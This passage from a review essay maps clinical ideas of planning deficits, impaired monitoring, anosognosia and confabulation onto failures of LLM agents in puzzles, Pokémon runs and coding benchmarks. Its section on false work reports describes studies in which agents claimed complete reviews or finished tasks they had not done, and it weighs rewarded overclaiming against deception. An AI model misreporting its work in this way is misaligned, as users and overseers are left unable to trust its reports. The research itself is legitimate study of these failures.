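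Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Apple's revised version drops them. His argument about length is weaker. An answer for 12 disks would have fitted within the limit at his estimate of ten tokens per move. Shojaee and colleagues also replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, well before the answer grew too long. The program shows that the models knew the method, but Apple had already given them the method and it didn't help. A person can likewise explain the method perfectly and still lose their place while carrying it out.

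In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of long outputs by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it handled as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat that held three, because few sequences of crossings solve them.

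Two copies of the model also took turns at the Tower of Hanoi. They usually made only legal moves but often went back and forth without making progress. This looks more like a failure to form or hold a plan than a failure to carry one out, but the usual accuracy measure would score it the same as a misplaced disk.

### Supplying the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of its five-letter words. On every turn, the model receives a word as its plan and only has to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

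Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it had to answer without reasoning first. Failure on a long task by itself is therefore poor evidence of bad planning.

Some of this is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't correct a mistake, its chance of completing N steps is pᴺ. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the length of run that the model can manage at that rate:

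H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps that half of runs survive | Chance of 255 correct steps (eight disks) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 | 8% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 77% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 97% |

A gain of less than one percentage point thus makes runs ten times longer. The three models in the table would look almost identical on a test of single steps. Small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks, which is the illusion that Sinha and colleagues' title refers to.

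A constant error rate doesn't explain the Apple results, though. If half the attempts at the eight-disk puzzle had gone wrong by move 40, accuracy per move would have been about 98.3%, and a model with that accuracy would solve the five-disk puzzle only 58% of the time. Claude almost always solved it. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. These figures are rough, but individual moves were evidently harder in the larger puzzles.

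### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model correctly updated its previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward did not count as a new mistake. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on. To find out why, they rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect, so the length of the text did not explain their decline. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning, and larger models were no more resistant to it than small ones.

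The finding contradicts the assumption that steps are independent, but it affects the table less than one might expect, because the survival figures concern runs without a single mistake and self-conditioning only begins after one. Calculating these figures requires the accuracy of a step when all earlier steps were correct, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses for this reason. An engineer who puts average accuracy into the formula, including the less accurate steps after a first mistake, will underestimate how long an agent can run without a mistake.

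Self-conditioning matters more when a task allows mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run of such a task as moving between a clean state, a contaminated state and final failure. In that model, survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects a problem and returns to the clean state. Two agents with the same accuracy per step could therefore have very different chances of surviving a long run. Sinha and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so their evidence for a causal effect is much stronger than that of Rahman and colleagues, who observed clusters of errors in real runs.

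Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers, so they presumably added up the numbers again from the start. An agent can do the same only if it can still recover the true state from its history or from the screen.

Reasoning helps less when a past mistake concerns the same problem the model is solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models wrong solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before solving it themselves. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 52% to 19% and GPT-5's from 87.5% to 82%. On other sets, the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not reliably prevent the drop. The wrong solutions mostly came from other models, so this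 effect is closely related to self-conditioning but not an example of it.

### Longer runs, and steps that fail every time

Within months of the Apple study, models could complete longer runs. Sinha and colleagues tested how many numbers a model could add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If steps were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), the small model GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a range of Tower of Hanoi problems without help. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model made 196 tool calls, each dependent on the last, to compute a file's digital fingerprint. With 99% accuracy per call, only 14% of such runs would succeed.

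The longest run came from a change of harness. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received only the current position and returned one move and the new position. The software discarded suspicious-looking answers and repeated the call until one answer led the others by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the correct one wins with probability

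pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the wrong answer would win about once in 96 million steps, so a million-step run would succeed about 99% of the time. The result is impressive engineering, but it is little evidence about whether the model can plan, because the model doesn't have to hold a plan for longer than one move.

Voting also works only if the model's mistakes vary. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used a similar one-move method, with the strategy supplied, on a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line. Most moves were easy, but at a few positions the model gave the same wrong answer more than half the time, so adding votes made that answer more likely to win. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved none of the puzzles with 15 checkers on each side but 96% of those with 16, which take more moves, so the number of moves can't explain the failure.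 When the model also had to predict the next few moves, and the software combined overlapping predictions, the model solved both sizes every time.

Pushkin and Abbé then sorted the errors of another model, o4-mini, into choosing the wrong move and recording the result wrongly. The model mostly chose wrong moves in the Tower of Hanoi but mostly recorded the board wrongly in the checkers puzzle, often by dropping one checker from a long row of identical ones. It failed for different reasons on two puzzles that seem to test the same ability, and a clinician who saw only the two low scores might have diagnosed a planning deficit in both.

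### Choices with distant consequences

Most real tasks don't come with a method, and newer models still have trouble when the result of a choice appears much later. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests models at forks in long tasks, where the later work determines which option was better. Accuracy fell as that later work got longer, and more reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.2 points lower at the highest effort setting than at the lowest, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 2.2 points higher. The models reasoned longest at the hardest forks, so they may have recognised the difficulty without being able to resolve it.

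Prompting an agent to think harder is therefore a poor test of planning, and making it work out where each option leads is a better one. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that judged one step at a time made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered, while agents that compared whole future paths stayed on course much longer and often recovered from errors. Its environments were fully predictable, though, which makes looking ahead unusually reliable. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that every model it tested was worse at predicting the next three actions than the next one, so an agent's forecasts may be wrong in less predictable tasks.

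An agent can also form a good plan and not follow it. In *YC-Bench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated business, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out correct strategies but failed to act on them, and went bankrupt in two of three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never went bankrupt and finished with about $1.27 million on average, while Sonnet averaged $103,000. Sonnet's failure is more like that of the patients who failed Shallice and Burgess's errands than like a misplaced disk, but three runs per model are too few for a firm diagnosis.

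Bad plans may also be more common than some failure counts suggest. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) traced failures of agents that operate computer programs back to their root causes. Planning and perception together accounted for 57.3% and execution for 19.1%, with most of the rest due to stopping at the wrong time. Two earlier datasets attributed 84.3% and 71.2% of errors to execution. Different tasks may explain part of the gap, but errors in the newer study became visible a median of 17 steps after their cause, and by then a planning error can look like an execution error, such as a wrong click.

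### Short-sightedness and "panic" in Pokémon

The games test planning for several goals at once, which puzzles do not. A close observer of Claude Opus 4.5 found it obsessed with its short-term goal and apparently uninterested in doing two things at once, even when both served the larger aim. It also gave little thought to the later consequences of an action. The models seldom had trouble with the broad plan, because they had learned in training which towns and gyms come next. They had trouble with the hours of play between those points, which no walkthrough covers in enough detail.

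In one episode, Opus 4.5 struggled with a move much like those that Goel and Grafman's patients found hard. In a maze called the Team Rocket Hideout, it was looking for an elevator to its right, but the only way forward started with arrow tiles on its left. It visited the spot dozens of times, seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those visits, and lost about 9,000 steps there. Poor vision doesn't fully explain this, because the agent usually recognised such tiles elsewhere. It may have failed to look left because its goal was on the right, or it may have seen the tiles and rejected them because they led the wrong way. Telling the agent that there were arrow tiles on its left, without saying where they led, would distinguish between these explanations.

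Opus 4.7 finished the game, but its planning improved less clearly than its results. Even its needless detour from Rock Tunnel involved real planning, because the model set an intermediate goal and kept the main one in mind. It also had better vision and new tools, so we can't tell from its success how much its planning improved.

To test whether an agent can plan for two goals at once, an investigator could offer it two equally long routes to a gym, one of which passes a shop that sells something on its shopping list. An agent that considers both goals should prefer the route past the shop. An agent that considers only the gym should choose each route about equally often, even if it can recite the list when asked.

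Gemini 2.5 Pro had a different problem when playing Pokémon, which Google's technical report calls "panic". When its team was low on health, the model repeated in its reasoning that it had to heal or escape, and while this lasted it sometimes stopped using its pathfinding tool altogether. This happened often enough for viewers of the livestream to notice.

The agent's plan to heal its weak team was sensible, but it stopped using a tool that could help it carry out the plan, just when it most needed a quick way out. The word "panic" suggests that fear disrupted its thinking, as it can in people, but Google did not measure the effect or isolate its cause. The repeated sentences about danger may have led the agent to overlook the tool, much as repeated failures can keep a loop going. An investigator could test this by deleting the repetitions while leaving the team weak. If the agent then returned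 to the tool, the repetitions had caused the lapse, and the weak team had only prompted the repetitions.

### What a clinical diagnosis would add

For most of these failures, engineers don't need the clinical term. Sinha and colleagues separated the plan from its execution more cleanly than any tower test does, because they could give the model the whole plan and rewrite its history. Even in patients, "planning deficit" is a vague diagnosis, because researchers disagree about what tower tests measure.

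But a split into planning and execution is too coarse. When o4-mini chose a wrong disk even though the prompt contained the strategy, it made an execution error under Sinha and colleagues' definition, but many engineers would call it a planning error. Investigators can design better tests by asking separately, as clinicians do with patients, whether the agent formed the plan, held it and carried it out. They can first give the agent a complete plan. If that doesn't help, the harness can show only the current step on each turn, so the agent doesn't have to keep its place. An agent that still fails probably has trouble with the step itself.

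Goel and Grafman's more original idea is that a plan of any length can be hard because it requires one step away from the goal. Engineers usually make planning tests harder by adding steps. They could instead build pairs of tasks with the same number of steps and the same controls, where only one task requires the agent to move away from its goal first. An agent that fails mainly at the tasks requiring this move would have a specific weakness that a longer context window or higher accuracy per step would probably not fix.

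## Diagnosing misjudged progress: monitoring, unawareness and confabulation

An agent can plan well and carry out each step correctly but still misjudge how much of the work it has done. It may then stop early or throw away notes it still needs. Clinicians have three terms for different ways patients misjudge how things are going.

Impaired monitoring is a failure to check one's own performance during a task, as when a patient pours milk beside the cup and keeps pouring. Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit, as when a patient with a paralysed arm insists that it works normally. Confabulation is a false memory or account produced without intent to deceive. A patient who has spent the week in hospital may describe a meeting he went to that morning, and may get up to leave for the next one. Monitoring concerns current actions, anosognosia concerns an ability, and confabulation mostly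 concerns the past.

A patient can have one of these problems without the others. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* reports that noticing an error just after making it does not correlate with knowing about one's deficits, and that the two depend on separate neural systems. An agent that overlooks a failed action may therefore need a different test from one that overrates its skill.

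### Levels of awareness and a second opinion

Bruce Crosson and colleagues divided awareness of a deficit into three levels, which *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale* describes as a pyramid. A man whose memory is poor after an accident has intellectual awareness if he knows that his memory is poor, perhaps only because his family told him. He has emergent awareness if he notices in the shop that he has forgotten what he came for, and anticipatory awareness if he expects to forget and writes a list before he leaves. Each level depends on the one below it. Problems with self-awareness affect 76% to 97% of patients with severe brain injury, depending on how researchers measure them.

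A language model can easily show intellectual awareness, because it can repeat what it has read about models misreading screenshots. It would show emergent awareness if it noticed that it had misread the current screenshot, and anticipatory awareness if it zoomed in before relying on an unclear tile.

Since patients who are unaware of a problem can't report it, clinicians also ask someone who knows them. The Dysexecutive Questionnaire lists 20 everyday problems, such as acting without thinking. The patient rates how often each occurs, from 0 (never) to 4 (very often), and a relative or carer rates the patient on the same list. If, for example, the patient's ratings total 18 and the carer's total 45, the patient probably underestimates the problems.

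The gap can have other causes, since an exhausted carer may rate harshly and some people rate everything mildly. Such questionnaires also don't show whether the patient notices a mistake while making it, which clinicians want to know. *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* classes them as measures of offline awareness, meaning reflection before or after a task.

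### Claimed progress minus verified progress

For an agent, the investigator can replace the carer's opinion with a fact. At fixed checkpoints, such as every 500 steps, the agent states how much of the task it has completed, and the investigator checks this against the game's memory or a set of hidden tests:

discrepancy = claimed progress − verified progress

The table gives invented numbers for two imaginary agents on the same task. Progress is the percentage of milestones reached. Between checkpoints 3 and 4, a setback undoes earlier work by both agents.

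| Checkpoint | Verified | Agent A claims | A's discrepancy | Agent B claims | B's discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 40 |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 |

Both agents overstate their progress by 20 points on average, but for different reasons. Agent A always overstates it by 20 points, so a reader can correct its reports by subtracting 20. Its claim fell by exactly as much as its real progress, which shows that it noticed the setback. Agent B was accurate until the setback and then missed it. No fixed correction would work for B, because its reports are wrong only after something has gone wrong, when the reader most needs them. B may have poor monitoring, but the investigator first has to check that the setback was visible to it.

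The investigator should fix the checkpoints in advance, because an agent that chooses when to report may report mainly after successes. Relying on final reports also loses data. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents control a robot by writing code, 69 of the 70 attempts without a usable claim of success or failure had run into a budget limit. As with questions about goals, the investigator should ask about progress in a saved copy of the run, since the question may prompt the agent to check its work.

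### A cave, an elevator and a cup of tea

Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved like agent B at Mt. Moon. When a lost battle sent it back, it believed it had already passed through the cave, so it claimed more progress just when it had lost some. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that the harness included a second copy of Claude that helped maintain the notes, but this did not prevent the mistake. The agent put itself at a disadvantage by deleting its route notes, which is a good reason to think the belief was an honest error.

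In the Team Rocket Hideout, Claude Opus 4.5 spent hours looking for an elevator and then mistook a grey wall for it, although it had seen the real one earlier. This looks more like a false perception than a false memory. A close observer of the run found the agent much more prone to such mistakes when it was intent on finding something. To test whether the goal caused the mistake, an investigator could show the same screenshot of the wall to two fresh copies of the model and tell only one of them to find an elevator. If only that copy reports an elevator, the goal is responsible. If both do, the model can't tell the wall from an elevator.

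Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* describes a longer-lasting error. While playing one of the original Pokémon games, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours trying to find tea for a thirsty guard who blocks the road. The guard wants tea in the later remakes, but that item does not exist in the originals, where the player has to bring him a drink from a vending machine.

The harness helped preserve such beliefs. It replaced the agent's history with a summary every 100 turns and condensed the summaries every 1,000 turns, and the agent also kept a list of goals. A false statement could appear in both the summaries and the goals, and each new summary could copy it. Google calls this "context poisoning" and notes that it could take a very long time to undo. In one case, the agent planned to walk into a house and out again to try to make a guard move.

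Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini read the agent's context and criticised its play. This critic was meant to catch hallucinations, but Google reports that it sometimes contributed to the agent's fixations. It had only the agent's account of the game, like a carer who knows only what the patient has told them. To give a useful second opinion, it would have needed its own access to the state of the game.

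The prompt for the second run told Gemini to disregard what it knew and play as if it were new to the game. Gemini then avoided several of these false beliefs, which suggests that some of them came from training. To find out why the belief about the tea persisted in the first run, an investigator could delete every mention of the tea from the goals and summaries and restart the agent. If the belief returns, the model's training is producing it again; if not, the written record was sustaining it.

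### Estimates of success before, during and after the work

Livestreams provide memorable examples of agents misjudging themselves, but they don't show how often it happens. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software-repair tasks and asked other copies of each model to estimate the chance of success (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*). Some copies saw only the task, some read the record of a run that was 25%, 50% or 75% complete, and some reviewed the finished code. None of the reviewers could run the tests.

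| Model | Mean estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After reviewing the finished code | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were mostly far too high, but Claude's were too low late in the run and more than twice the true rate for the finished code. These models seem to rate work low when it is unfinished and high when it is finished, whatever its quality. Estimates also fell during successful runs by about as much as during failed ones, so the decline could not be used to predict failure.

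The AUROC measures how well estimates separate success from failure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Adding 20 points to every estimate leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it is not affected by agent A's constant optimism. The copies that saw only the task scored between 0.53 and 0.64, and those that reviewed the finished code scored between 0.51 and 0.58. All three models did slightly better before the work than after it, though the differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the models' awareness does not follow Crosson's pyramid, in which patients find it harder to anticipate a problem than to recognise one.

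When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copies to look for bugs before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an incorrect one-line change an 85% chance of being right, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the new field and gave it 25%. But for GPT, the instruction lowered estimates equally for good and bad code, which only corrects constant optimism. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered them more for bad code, but this difference was not statistically significant.

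The models were poor judges of code in general, so these results should not be called anosognosia, which is unawareness of one's own deficit. The copies that made the estimates had not done the work themselves, and they were overconfident about other models' code too. GPT rated its own model's code 23 points higher than other code, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, came closer to testing self-assessment by having each agent state its confidence at every step. Five open models answered hard questions that required long web searches or expert knowledge. Mean confidence halfway through the runs was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separated successful runs from failed ones, was at most 0.60 at that point. It rose to 0.85 at the end, although the agents were still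 overconfident.

The signal halfway through may be weak because agents later change direction, even if they monitor their progress well. On the main web-search benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one clear change of direction, and the average was 8.5. An agent may be rightly confident in its current search but drop it three steps later, so its earlier confidence says little about the final answer. On terminal tasks, where actions leave lasting changes and agents switch less, confidence halfway through predicted the outcome better (AUROC 0.66 to 0.78). Li and colleagues also found that restarting agents that ended with low confidence worked better than interrupting them whenever their confidence dropped during the run.

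Training can improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for confidence that matched the final result, which made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of that result. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) found that untrained agents' estimates of progress differed by less than two points on average between successful and failed runs. After training, the gap was between 6 and 32 points, depending on model size, but the trained agents made their estimates in retrospect, so hindsight may explain part of the gain. Bad self-estimates therefore don't have to come from a fixed inability. Most training rewards the result and does little to reward accurate estimates of the chance of success.

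### Progress that the agent cannot see

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) asked an agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access counted the sign-ups. The agent claimed in all 54 rounds that its change would help, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a testimonial and more text, lowered them to 91, but the agent described each of these as an improvement.

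The discrepancy in that run grows as it does for agent B, but the diagnosis is different because the agent received no sign-up figures, only its own claims from earlier rounds, and so had no setback to notice. A web designer without sales figures would make the same mistake. The claims are also weak evidence of misjudgement, because anyone who changes a page to get more sign-ups will say that the change should work.

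Using a stronger model to judge the changes did not solve the problem. It read the complete files and was told to reject doubtful changes, yet 44% of the changes it accepted made matters worse. When Park and Choi set a task whose requirements anyone could check by reading the page, the same judge accepted no useless changes. The pilot had only three runs per condition, but it supports checking whether an agent could have seen its actual progress before blaming its monitoring.

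### Reports of work that did not happen

Coding agents leave a record of every file they open, so researchers can check an agent's report of what it covered without judging the quality of the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and report what the review had covered. All the files fitted in the context window. A file counted as read if the agent saw at least one line that appeared only in that file.

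Even by this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file.

Similar reports occur in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a job item by item. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete and the feature worked, but the developer immediately got an error about a missing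 database column.

### Honest error, rewarded overclaiming and deception

At least three explanations could account for a false report. The agent may have made an honest error because it lacked the relevant evidence or misread it. It may have learned to overclaim in training because graders who saw only the final report preferred reports of success. Or it may be deceiving the reader, making the false claim in order to create a false belief. Learned overclaiming is hard to classify as either honest error or deception, since it can mislead people systematically without any plan to do so.

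Honest error alone does not explain several findings. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) examined 21 false reports of completion in one task. In six of them, the agent had checked the target, read that nothing was there and reported success anyway. The agent had not checked at all in only one. The errors also tend to overstate progress, whereas random slips of memory should sometimes make an agent understate it. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

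In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Honestly losing track can't be the whole explanation, because someone might overlook two files out of fifty that way, but forty-five would be hard to overlook. Agents sometimes delegated the reading and may have trusted the other agents' reports, but this can't be the whole explanation either, because the GPT models still misled the reader in nearly all incomplete reviews when the researchers prohibited delegation.

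The explanation that training rewarded overclaiming fits these results well. It also has some support from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models still left the reader with a false impression in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether rewards caused the behaviour, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

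An agent that withdraws a claim as soon as a user challenges it may not have known the claim was false when it made it. Yang and colleagues built their classification from 339 claims that agents withdrew after such challenges. In one of their examples, the agent had claimed to repair a database and found out that the repair discarded every command only by re-examining its code, which it should have done earlier.

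An investigator can separate the explanations better by restarting the run several times from just before the report, changing one condition each time. The investigator can give one copy a list of the files and ask it to mark the ones it opened. If it marks them correctly, the information was available to it, and a loss of memory can't explain the false report. The investigator can tell another copy that an incomplete review is acceptable as long as it lists the gaps. If the false claims disappear, the agent had probably been writing what it expected a grader to want. The investigator can tell a third copy that someone will compare the report with the record, and a fourth that nobody can. False claims that appear mainly when nobody can check would point towards deception, although an agent might also be more careful when it expects a check.

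After an agent reports a complete review, the investigator can also test whether it believes its report by giving it a follow-up task that requires the contents of a file it didn't read. An agent that believes its report should work from memory and get the contents wrong. If it first opens the file without saying so, it was probably treating the file as unread. A careful agent might reopen any file, so the investigator has to compare this with how often the agent reopens files it has read.

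Clinicians use similar evidence when they call a false account a confabulation. A patient who gets up to leave for an imaginary meeting is acting on the story and has little to gain from it. The same is true of Claude when it deleted its Mt. Moon notes and of Gemini when it searched for the tea. A false final report usually provides no such evidence, because the run ends before the agent can act on the report or be affected by it. Confabulation by definition excludes intent to deceive, so calling such a report a confabulation rules out deception without testing for it. "False report" is the better term until someone has tested for deception.

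### How much of each diagnosis carries over

Impaired monitoring is the most useful of the three constructs. It describes agents that check a result, read that it is wrong and carry on, provided the investigator has ruled out deception and overclaiming. Some functional evidence supports the comparison, since instructions to look for faults improved some models' estimates, and an outside prompt to check one's work is also a natural aid for patients. Nobody has shown that the mechanisms are alike. The label can be tested, because an agent with impaired monitoring should correct mistakes that produce an error message and miss equally serious ones that produce none. The terminal and software runs described earlier partly fit this prediction, but the two kinds of mistake weren't matched for difficulty.

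In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) damaged four models by quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and asked the models whether anything was wrong with them. Moderately damaged models answered no differently from undamaged ones. Yet a simple classifier could read the degree of damage from the models' internal activity with nearly perfect accuracy, so the models contained information about the damage that their answers did not reflect.

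This resembles anosognosia less than it seems to. Moderate quantization had almost no visible effect on the models' text, so they may have had hardly any deficit to notice, whereas a patient who denies a paralysed arm has a deficit that other people can easily see. The functional comparison also fails, because watching a video of themselves helps some patients, but showing the models their own text did not help. When Izawa and colleagues trained a model to report its damage, it succeeded only for the kinds of quantization it had seen in training, which suggests that it had learned labels for particular patterns. A fairer test would impair an ability the agent needs, such as reading small text on the screen, and measure whether the agent predicts failure on tasks that require that ability while staying confident about the rest. The existing evidence gives no reason to expect the label "anosognosic"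 to predict an agent's failures better than "overconfident" does.

Confabulation describes a few cases well. Patients who confabulate often put real memories in the wrong context, and Gemini's belief about the tea was correct for a different game. The resemblance weakens once the belief is in the agent's summaries, because a patient's false memory is not stored in a file that someone can edit. Functional and mechanistic evidence is missing. The construct also does poorly at predicting false reports of finished work. If agents were filling gaps in memory, the false claims should cluster where the record is missing, but the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested made them even though their context windows had room for everything they needed. A good next experiment would be to put the list of files the agent opened directly above the request for a report. The false claims should stop if they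 come from a gap in memory, but continue if they come from a habit of claiming success.

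## Confirming a diagnosis by adding or removing a support

A support is something outside the model that does part of its work, such as a note, a map, a reminder, a critic, or a list of opened files placed above the request for a report. An investigator can check a diagnosis by adding a support to see whether the failure goes away, or by removing one to see whether a failure appears.

### Single and double dissociations

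The scores in this table are hypothetical and could belong to three people or to one agent with three versions of its harness. Higher scores are better.

| Person | Agent | Keeps to its goals | Finds its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | All supports in place | 95 | 90 |
| Patient P | Without its goal list | 40 | 88 |
| Patient Q | Without its map | 93 | 45 |

Patient P shows a single dissociation. We can conclude that P lacks something the goal test requires and still has enough of whatever the way-finding test requires, but not that the tests draw on separate abilities. If both depend on one general ability, and keeping to goals takes 80 units of it while finding the way takes 50, then with 60 units left P will fail the goal test and pass the way-finding test.

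Patient Q rules this explanation out, because nobody can have enough of a single ability for the test that takes 80 units but too little for the test that takes 50. P and Q form a double dissociation, which is good evidence for at least two abilities but doesn't identify them. For example, Q may get lost because of poor eyesight or a poor memory for places.

A score that stays the same is evidence only if it could have changed. If the way-finding test were so easy that every patient passed it, P's normal score would mean very little.

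### Why an investigator can do this with an agent

A clinician who has found patient P can't create patient Q, and has to wait for a stroke or an accident to damage the right area. It will usually damage other areas too, and P and Q will also differ in age, education and how they have adapted to their injuries. With an agent, the investigator can start from a saved state, remove the goal list, put it back and then remove the map. Engineers call this kind of experiment an ablation. Every row of the table then describes the same model, though each row still needs many runs.

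Removing a support from the harness is more like taking away a patient's diary than like injuring the brain. Clinicians can also compare how a patient does with and without a support. *Google Calendar* is a single-case experiment on a phone-based reminder system for a man with a brain injury, who had rejected other memory aids because they might be stigmatising.

If an agent gets worse without its goal list, it was relying on the list, but this doesn't show that the model is unusually bad at remembering goals. A healthy person who shops from a list will also forget things if someone takes the list away halfway through.

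### Removing an agent's plan

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt at a dissociation in agents. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. An ordinary program, called the Executive, keeps all the records, and the language model can only submit proposals in a fixed format. When the model proposes a rule of the game, it has to log a prediction before it acts, and the Executive accepts the rule only if the prediction comes true.

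Arjmandi could switch off two parts of this system separately. The commitment store holds a plan that the agent consults as it acts. The binding repair lists each active goal beside the object it concerns, always in the same place in the prompt. Binding here means keeping a goal attached to the right object, so an agent that means to press a blue switch but presses a red one has made a binding error.

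The program scores every step for which it has a plan. A step counts as a binding error if the agent takes the planned action on the wrong object, and as abandonment if the agent neither takes the planned action nor acts on the planned object. Without the commitment store, there is no plan to compare the agent's steps with, so the program works out the plan the full system would have made and does not show it to the model.

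| Parts switched on | Binding error | Plan abandonment | Scored steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.00 | 0.00 | up to 96 |
| Commitment store only | 0.00 | 0.00 | up to 72 |
| Binding repair only | 0.00 | 1.00 | up to 394 |
| Neither | undefined | undefined | none |

Removing the commitment store raised abandonment from 0 to 1.00, the maximum, and left binding error at 0. These scores come from one game, with three runs for each of the first three rows, although the whole project covered 52 runs. One of the three runs without the commitment store never produced a plan to score, so the 1.00 is based on two runs.

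For a double dissociation, removing the binding repair should have raised binding error, but it didn't in this game or in a second one with more aimed actions. Arjmandi acknowledges that the experiment can't show this half of the pattern. Ordinary code works out which object an action has hit and catches a wrong hit before it can corrupt the agent's records. Because this design kept binding error at zero, the result is at most a weak single dissociation, and we don't know whether the model's own ability to bind goals to objects was intact.

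The abandonment score has a problem that Arjmandi does not discuss. Without the commitment store, the model never sees the plan that the program scores it against. The score of 1.00 therefore shows that the model, without the store, did not choose the steps the full system would have chosen. That is informative about the store, but it isn't evidence that the agent had a plan and lost it. A better test would show the model the plan once, remove the store and measure how long the agent follows the plan.

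It is also unclear whether the plans were any good. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs, with or without the supports, and Arjmandi says this rules out any claim about performance.

The fourth row is of some interest despite its missing scores, because Arjmandi also recorded whether the agent formed any hypothesis about the effects of its actions. It did so in all three runs with both parts, all three without the binding repair, two of three without the commitment store, and none of the four without either. Each part may have been able to substitute for the other, although the numbers of runs are very small. An investigator who removed only one support at a time would miss this.

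Arjmandi's checks on the measurements are better than the dissociation. The software automatically discards a run if, for example, more than a quarter of the model's proposals to any part of the system break the rules. It discarded four of the first eight runs, each because of a defect in the system. Separately, a bug credited 96 clicks in one run to the wrong object, which made the agent appear to drift.

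### Memory and control in a science game

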